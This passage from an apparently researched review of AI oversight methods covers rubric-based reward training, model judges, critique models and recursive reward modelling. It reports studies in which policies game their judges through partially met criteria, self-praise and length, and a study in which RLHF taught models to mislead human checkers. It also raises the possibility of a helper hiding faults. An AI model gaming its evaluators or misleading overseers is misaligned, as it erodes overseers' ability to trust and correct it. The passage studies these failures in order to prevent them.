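| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric to the overall rating raised the score by 8.1 points, showing the judge a reference answer raised it by 7.8, and doing both raised it by 12. The 32.0% score with the rubric alone is more relevant to training beyond human performance, because people may be unable to write good reference answers to the hardest prompts.

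Another alternative is to train a reward model on pairwise comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Gunjal and colleagues argue that these reward models tend to rely on length and formatting and need a lot of data. But they didn't train a policy on pairwise comparisons, so their experiments can't show which signal is better. One advantage of a pairwise judge is that it can penalise a fault nobody thought to list in a rubric.

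Researchers have also trained models to write rubrics. Rubric-ARM, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses alternating rounds of reinforcement learning to produce an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, tested it on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Using Rubric-ARM's rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini gave the better answer the higher score 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% using rubrics that the general-purpose model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote on request. Rubric-ARM did better on difficult chat questions (78.3% against 74.7%) and much worse on safety questions (74.1% against 89.9%). Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that trained rubric writers do not transfer well to new fields. But they were promoting a rival method, and the two rubric writers started from different models.

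### Earlier signs that policies learn to please their judges

When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarization model too hard against their reward model, its summaries got worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they trained a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

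People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programming problems.

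Gunjal and colleagues suggested that explicit criteria might be harder to exploit than a learned score, and left this for others to test.

### Criteria that the judge wrongly credits

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

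To find out when the judges were wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mark the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training, so the policy could not learn the panel's weaknesses. Since everything else was identical, any difference between the judge's score and the panel's came from their verdicts on individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a better reference, but not as ground truth. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

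The main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the judge had rejected at the previous checkpoint and now accepted. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate of wrongly credited criteria is 40%. This is a conservative estimate, because a criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as wrongly credited.

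| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

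With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of what the judge had newly credited. This rate covers only recent changes, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of all the judge's marks were wrong. It can also rise because real improvements become rarer.

On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge was right far more often than wrong, so its J, the measure from the previous section, was almost certainly positive. This did not stop the policy from exploiting the judge, because the judge's errors followed patterns that the policy could learn.

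On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way as the 7-billion-parameter one.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. A judge might credit "warns about blood pressure and kidney damage" when the answer mentions only blood pressure. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, for example by treating "check with your doctor" as an implied warning. In 29%, it accepted a different claim on the same topic, such as a warning that ibuprofen can upset the stomach.

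The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in almost the same proportions, so better judges seem to share the weaknesses of worse ones. The proportions also suggest that splitting every compound criterion into separate ones is an easy precaution.

Policies don't learn to exploit every flaw in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two tasks. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478.

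On the instruction-following task, the policy was exploiting the favoured words by step 116 but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful answers, so ordinary learning helped spread them, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers. When the policy learned to praise itself on the medical task, its HealthBench score fell to 36.1, from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

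### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Training against an incomplete rubric can produce a worse policy even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not.

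On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

A likely explanation is the make-up of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% depended on whether a claim was true or whether the answer avoided a fault. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way the answer could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

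This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training condition only once. The verdicts without a rubric also came from models, which may be biased toward shorter answers, but that bias alone would not explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the marks. In a sum, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones, as answer B nearly did in the ibuprofen example. The study measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

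As expected from these numbers, training raised Qwen3-4B's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate doctor-written criteria, which were not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

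The proposed remedy is to put related criteria into groups and credit a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the warning and the alternative painkiller formed one group in the ibuprofen rubric, answers A and B would both lose the group's full weight of 1.7 and score 0.41. Only an answer with both pieces of advice could score higher.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Having the judge give one mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' experience with implicit aggregation. The full method also adds to each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, above the 26.0 from ordinary rubric training but below the untrained model's 54.1.

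The damage depends on the field. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the policy trained on summed criteria in dialogue and creative writing. They disagreed about science.

### Longer rule sets and more lenient judges

Adding criteria to a rubric can fill gaps, but judges become more lenient about each rule when they see many at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The judges checked whether replies broke any of the rules, both with all the rules in view and with one rule at a time.

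In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules. Liao and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, excused a reply that told a tipsy passenger to take over from a drunker driver.

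Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from what its verdicts on the separate rules imply. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and on 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected, since a judge giving 57 separate verdicts has 57 chances to report a violation by mistake. But judges were also more lenient on individual rules when given the full set. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set than when judged separately, and the rate was nearly always lower.

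If a model judge's verdicts are inconsistent, that doesn't show which one is wrong. The judge may be right to excuse a brusque reply in an emergency, just as lawyers read a clause in light of the clauses around it. The problem is that the judge decides which rules to set aside, and whoever wrote the rules may never find out.

This result matters for rubric training because judges often grade all the criteria in one call to save money, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. But most rubrics have far fewer than 57 rules, and Liao and colleagues did not test how the judge's leniency affects a policy trained against it.

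Telling the judge to go through the rules one by one made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues rewarded the judge Gemma-4-31B for giving a verdict on the whole set that matched its earlier separate verdicts, the share of conversations it judged inconsistently fell from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to state their priorities and exceptions also helped. With the two best rewrites, the same judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 18% and 21% of all test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on only 4%.

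### Making a rubric harder to exploit

A stronger judge lowers the exploitation rate but costs more, and it doesn't address faults that the rubric omits. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the weak judge but dropped a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. They always kept at least three criteria and calculated the reward from those that remained. They scored all the answers in a group on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable.

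The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to score for organisation, is no longer rewarded at every step. But dropping a criterion can also make a step favour the worse answer. If the warning drops out of the ibuprofen rubric for one step, answer B scores a perfect 1.0 and answer A scores 0.63. Over many steps these effects average out. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged apart from its scale and adds noise, most of all to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

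They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. It gave the 8-billion-parameter model these scores:

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
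| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed a policy's best score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if only one of a pair is dropped, the other still rewards the same trick. With a dropout rate of 50%, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block, so that both are dropped 50% of the time. This further raised scores late in training in both fields and at all three model sizes.

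The table also shows how much the results depend on when training stops. In science, the ordinary run's best score was 10 points higher than the average late score with dropout, so a developer who had stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have had the better policy. But the training reward keeps rising after the peak, so it can't be used to find it, and having a panel of expensive models grade every checkpoint may cost too much.

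Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average over the answers of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

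They divide each log-probability by the length of the answer. The gap is normally negative, since the policy wrote the answers with the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without it, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy learns to exploit the judge instead, its answers without the rubric stop getting closer to those it writes with it, and the gap levels off or widens again.

In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak judges, both happened in the middle of training, but the training reward was still at or near its maximum at the end.

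The gap can't reveal faults that the rubric omits, because the panel whose scores it follows used the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. But judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the policy from that run.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for omissions in the rubric before training starts. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The only criterion in one early rubric was whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia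 got full marks. The model that writes the bad answers resembles the critic in debate, but it attacks the rubric instead of the policy's answers.

On the nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best earlier method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew during repair, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

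Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with rubrics from each method. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. They raised the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next-best method. These results show less exploitation of length and formatting, but GPT-4.1 judged every comparison, so the gains could still partly reflect other preferences that the models share. The method also depends on a model to recognise serious faults, which is hardest on tasks where the policy knows more than the judge.

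### Whether a rubric can take a model past its author

A rubric's author needs to recognise the parts of a good answer but needn't be able to combine them. A doctor might list twenty things an ideal reply would cover but never write a reply that covers them all, so a policy trained on her list could write better replies than she does. Gunjal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since policies trained on rubrics scored far higher than one trained to imitate expert answers (35.9% against 20.4%). But a 7-billion-parameter imitator may write much worse answers than the experts it copies, and the study did not compare the policies with the experts.

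The policy also stops learning from a prompt once all its answers earn full marks, even if one is much better than the rest. Yang, Guo and colleagues' policies came close to this point. Late in training, the weak judge gave the 8-billion-parameter medical policy 98% of the available reward on its training rubrics. Any further improvement would have required new criteria, written by an author who could see what the answers still lacked.

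A written rubric may leave out some of what an expert knows. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater studied this problem with the AI company Thinking Machines in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They chose six routine tasks from investors' work, such as deciding whether a news article is worth reading. The investors found these tasks trivial but struggled to explain how they made their decisions.

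Su and colleagues tested five leading models, released between February and May 2026. The models agreed with the investors' labels about half the time when given a plain description of each task, and 74% to 78% of the time when given detailed instructions from the investors. Automatic methods for improving the instructions did not raise agreement further. The investors wanted at least 80% agreement before they would rely on a system in their daily work.

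The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled examples. The first labels came from non-experts and were often wrong. To avoid paying experts to relabel every example, the researchers trained a model on these labels and sent the investors only the examples where its answer still differed from the label. After training on the corrected labels, Bridgewater's model matched the investors' labels 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best of the other models.

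The written instructions here served as a rubric and accounted for most of the improvement over a plain description. The labels seem to have reflected some judgement that the instructions missed, although the trained model also differed from the others in its architecture and in how much training it had on these tasks. Leading models have improved since May 2026 and may now do better with the same instructions.

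Neither method could have shown a model surpassing the investors, because the investors' labels served as the ground truth. If the model selected an important article that they had dismissed, the test would have counted it as a mistake. To find out whether the model's judgement was better than theirs, Bridgewater would need another measure, such as the returns on investments that the model's selections led to.

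## Helping the judge with critiques, decomposition and recursive reward modelling

A judge with a rubric still has to decide whether an output meets each criterion. Checking that "every claim has a source that supports it" could take days for a 200-page report. One remedy is to give the judge a helper, such as a model that reads the sources or points out flaws. The developer then has to make sure the helper is reliable, which again means judging a model's output.

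### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains helpers in stages. People first train a model on a task they can judge alone. This model helps them judge a harder task, and a new model learns from their assisted judgements. The new model then helps them judge a still harder task, and so on.

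Suppose a city official has to train a model that writes 200-page research reports on questions such as how to reduce flooding. She isn't a hydrologist and has no time to read every report, so she first trains two helper models.

She starts with a citation checker. It receives one claim and its source, judges whether the source supports the claim, and quotes the relevant passage. She can confirm each answer in a few minutes, so she trains the checker on her own verdicts.

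Next she trains a chapter reviewer, which lists the most serious faults in one chapter. She can't judge its reviews unaided, because a chapter may cite eighty sources, and a review that misses a misquoted study looks just like a review of a chapter with no misquotations. The citation checker checks all eighty and shows her the four that look wrong. She reads those four passages, marks down the reviews that missed real errors, and trains the reviewer on her scores.

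The policy then writes whole reports, and the reviewer gives the judge a page on every chapter. She uses these pages to compare reports without reading any of them in full, and her comparisons train the policy. Leike and colleagues liken the arrangement to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below them.

The procedure works only if judging a report breaks down into easier tasks, and if the citation checker's mistakes don't lead the reviewer to make bigger ones. The helpers also have to be honest. A reviewer rewarded for reviews the official likes might learn to leave out faults she would never discover.

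Leike and colleagues add that the breakdown must be exhaustive, because training can worsen any aspect that nobody assesses. In the example, nobody checks whether the report should have considered moving people off the flood plain. They suggest that one model could propose a breakdown and another could point out what is missing. They leave open whether errors accumulate from stage to stage.

### Splitting the question instead

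*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced *iterated amplification*, in which the person splits a question into smaller ones instead of evaluating an answer. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes each copy better, so the person and the copies can answer harder questions together, and the model learns from those answers too.

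One example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person asks copies of the model which design would serve more people, what each would cost and what might go wrong. A copy can split the question about cost into construction and maintenance. The person decides how to weigh the answers, so the model learns the person's values along with the facts.

In recursive reward modelling, the policy can write its report in any way, and the helpers work only on judging it. The policy may therefore find an approach that nobody would have thought of, as long as the official can recognise its merits with help. In iterated amplification, the model instead learns to reproduce answers that the person assembled from smaller ones. Leike and colleagues nevertheless describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses rewards in place of imitation.

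Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the same shuffle rearranges 64 items repeatedly, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after, for example, 20 shuffles. The program splits this into two questions for the model, first where the item is after 10 shuffles, and then where an item in that position would be after another 10.

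The model began with random answers and learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment shows that the training process can work without a supply of correct answers. But these puzzles can be split perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up real questions.

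### Summarising novels in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied decomposition to a more natural task, summarising novels. A program cut each novel into short sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at each stage. They worked only from the text the model was given, so they didn't need to read the book. Without this method, each judgement on a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

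Labellers read 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was far below the average for human-written summaries.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries from any single stage, because mistakes from every stage ended up in the final text. Training on all stages worked no better than training on only the opening part of each book.

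Splitting the text caused some mistakes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through details that are each too small to appear in a summary of their section.

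Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they would probably get the dance right. But a person who judges a long report from reviews of its individual chapters still faces the same difficulty. Every chapter of the flood report might look sound even if chapter 2 assumes that the city will grow and chapter 7 assumes that it will shrink.

### How errors compound

Suppose the official's verdict on a report depends on five sub-checks, each 95% reliable, and all five have to be right. If the checks go wrong independently, the chance that all of them are right is

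0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If each of the five depends on five smaller checks that are each 95% reliable, the probability that all 25 checks are correct drops to 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28.

Redundancy can recover much of this loss. If three checkers do each check and the majority decides, a check fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this raises the reliability of one check from 95% to 99.3%. But three copies of the same model will often miss the same things. The table includes a case in which a blind spot shared by all three checkers causes three fifths of each one's mistakes.

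| | All 5 checks right | All 25 checks right |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 77% | 28% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 96% | 83% |
| Majority of three, shared blind spot | 85% | 45% |
| Majority of three, identical mistakes | 77% | 28% |

Cross-checking avoids some shared mistakes by using different evidence. For example, if a model misreads a cost in the text, comparing its figure with the total in a table may reveal the error. If cross-checks catch four out of five mistakes and add none of their own, each check's reliability rises from 95% to 99%, and all five checks are right 95% of the time.

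The 77% figure doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. If the official accepts only reports that pass all five checks, she accepts 77% of sound reports. She accepts a report with one faulty part only if the check on that part misses the fault and the other four checks pass, which happens about 4% of the time. Her J, the difference between these two rates, is 0.73, so training would still reward sound reports much more than faulty ones. But if a report has a fault that none of the five checks covers, she accepts it 77% of the time, as often as a sound one. Her J for such faults is zero, so an incomplete breakdown can do more damage than unreliable checks.

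These calculations also treat reliability as fixed, but it will fall if the policy learns to write citations that the checker misreads.

In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the team of a person and copies of the model was slightly less accurate at each level than a single copy was on puzzles one level easier, because the team needed several correct answers from the copies.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

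The simplest way to help the judge is to have a model write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model.

People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. To check that people weren't simply accepting the model's critiques, the researchers also used summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid in the assisted group and 73% in the unassisted group, so the critiques did not noticeably lower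 people's standards.

Saunders and colleagues also compared what the model could detect with what it could explain. They had it choose the better of two summaries, once by its own estimate of whether each contained a flaw, and once by how serious people rated its written criticisms. Its own estimates led to better choices, and this advantage did not clearly shrink in larger models. The model therefore had information about the summaries that was missing from its critiques. It may have been unable to put the problem into words rather than dishonest, but the judge misses the flaw in either case.

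Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The company paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what was wrong, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

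CriticGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than experienced programmers did, although the programmers spent around fifty minutes on a typical review. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported nonexistent problems more often than people did. Programmers who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone.

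McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These results show that the critic could direct people to mistakes that ordinary labelling had missed. They don't mean that a quarter of all "flawless" answers were seriously flawed, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out.

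Neither study trained a policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues considered this test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies. They warn that this assumption could be wrong if critics introduce consistent biases that a policy could learn to exploit.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, a person could judge a critique of the critique instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each level in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions. Others criticised two of these answers and gave their own verdict, and others did the same with two critiques.

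A person who judges two critiques draws on the work of five people, so the fair comparison is a vote that takes the same total effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | One answer | Vote among answers | One critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
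| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the increase came from having more people work on the question. Each question is worth 1.6 points, and critiques of critiques beat the better of the two votes by 4 points in mathematics and by less than 2 in the other subjects.

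The participants also judged work by models that were better at the questions than they were. On difficult mathematics questions, they got 43.8% right alone, and the model Qwen2.5-72B got 63.3%. People who criticised the model's answers reached 68.8%, and those who judged its critiques of its own answers reached 70.3%. Recursive reward modelling needs a weaker judge and a stronger model to do better together than either does alone. They did so here, but beat the model by only a few questions. Adding a third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

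Models did much worse without people. When Qwen2.5-14B judged two answers that were both right, it was right 98.4% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it was right 1.1% of the time, and when the answers disagreed, it did little better than chance, at 55.5%. It mostly accepted whatever the two answers agreed on, so adding more levels could hardly correct a shared mistake.

### A critic that learns alongside the policy

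Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, did train a policy with a critic's help. They start from the observation that an output is fully correct only if its worst part is correct:

reward for the whole output = lowest reward among its parts

If a critic could always find the worst part of an output, checking that part would replace checking every part. In one paper's main experiment, the policy wrote short biographies, and the critic picked one claim it expected to be false. An automatic checker then compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward if the claim was false, and the policy earned one otherwise. Training both models on these rewards made the critic better at finding errors and the policy better at avoiding them.

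With eight-sentence biographies and the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800. The test covered biographies of only 50 people, so the saving in checks is more convincing than the small gain in accuracy over the rival.

The critic had to keep learning. In a smaller version of the experiment, a policy trained with a frozen critic reached about the same accuracy as one trained with a learning critic (82.5% and 81.7%), but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training. In a similar experiment with code, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted, while a learning critic's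 share stayed above 39%.

The method also depends on the outside checker. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the policy became slightly worse than before training. A trained critic therefore reduces the effort of checking when a reliable check exists, but it doesn't supply one for a business strategy or a research plan.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. They built judges for this task, which had no reliable automatic check.

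The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. A judge model, the *verifier*, learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was

verifier's reward = 1 − |predicted score − mathematicians' score|

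This reward had a loophole, because a verifier that correctly predicted a score of 0 earned the full reward even when the flaws it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's criticisms as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those scores. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct prediction with invented flaws earned little or nothing.

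The meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's predictions stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than writing better criticisms.

The next step was to train the policy, which Shao and colleagues call the proof generator. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment too:

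reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

P is the verifier's score for the proof. A measures how close the policy's score for its own proof is to P, using the same formula as the verifier's reward. M is the meta-verifier's score for the written self-assessment. The table shows the highest reward a policy can earn in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
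|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem gets more reward for acknowledging this than for claiming its proof is correct, and still more for finding and fixing the mistake. This incentive covers only mistakes the verifier can find. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, the policy loses reward by pointing out the flaw.

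As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler, and mathematicians needed longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced this marking with repeated model checks. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier examined every criticism several times. If enough confirmed criticisms supported the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no criticism held up, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. They used the new labels to train a better verifier, and used that verifier to train a better policy.

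This process produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The process combines redundancy with cross-checking, but its checks can share blind spots. When every check misses a flaw, the proof gets full marks, and the next verifier learns from that incorrect label.

Mathematicians marked the final tests. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of another from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both are gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

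Human contestants have six hours for the twelve Putnam problems, while the model could use far more effort. For each problem it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and wrote up to 512 revisions per round for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The scores therefore reflect this search as well as the training, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The checks were still informative, since the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64, and on the others the model usually identified the real gaps in its work.

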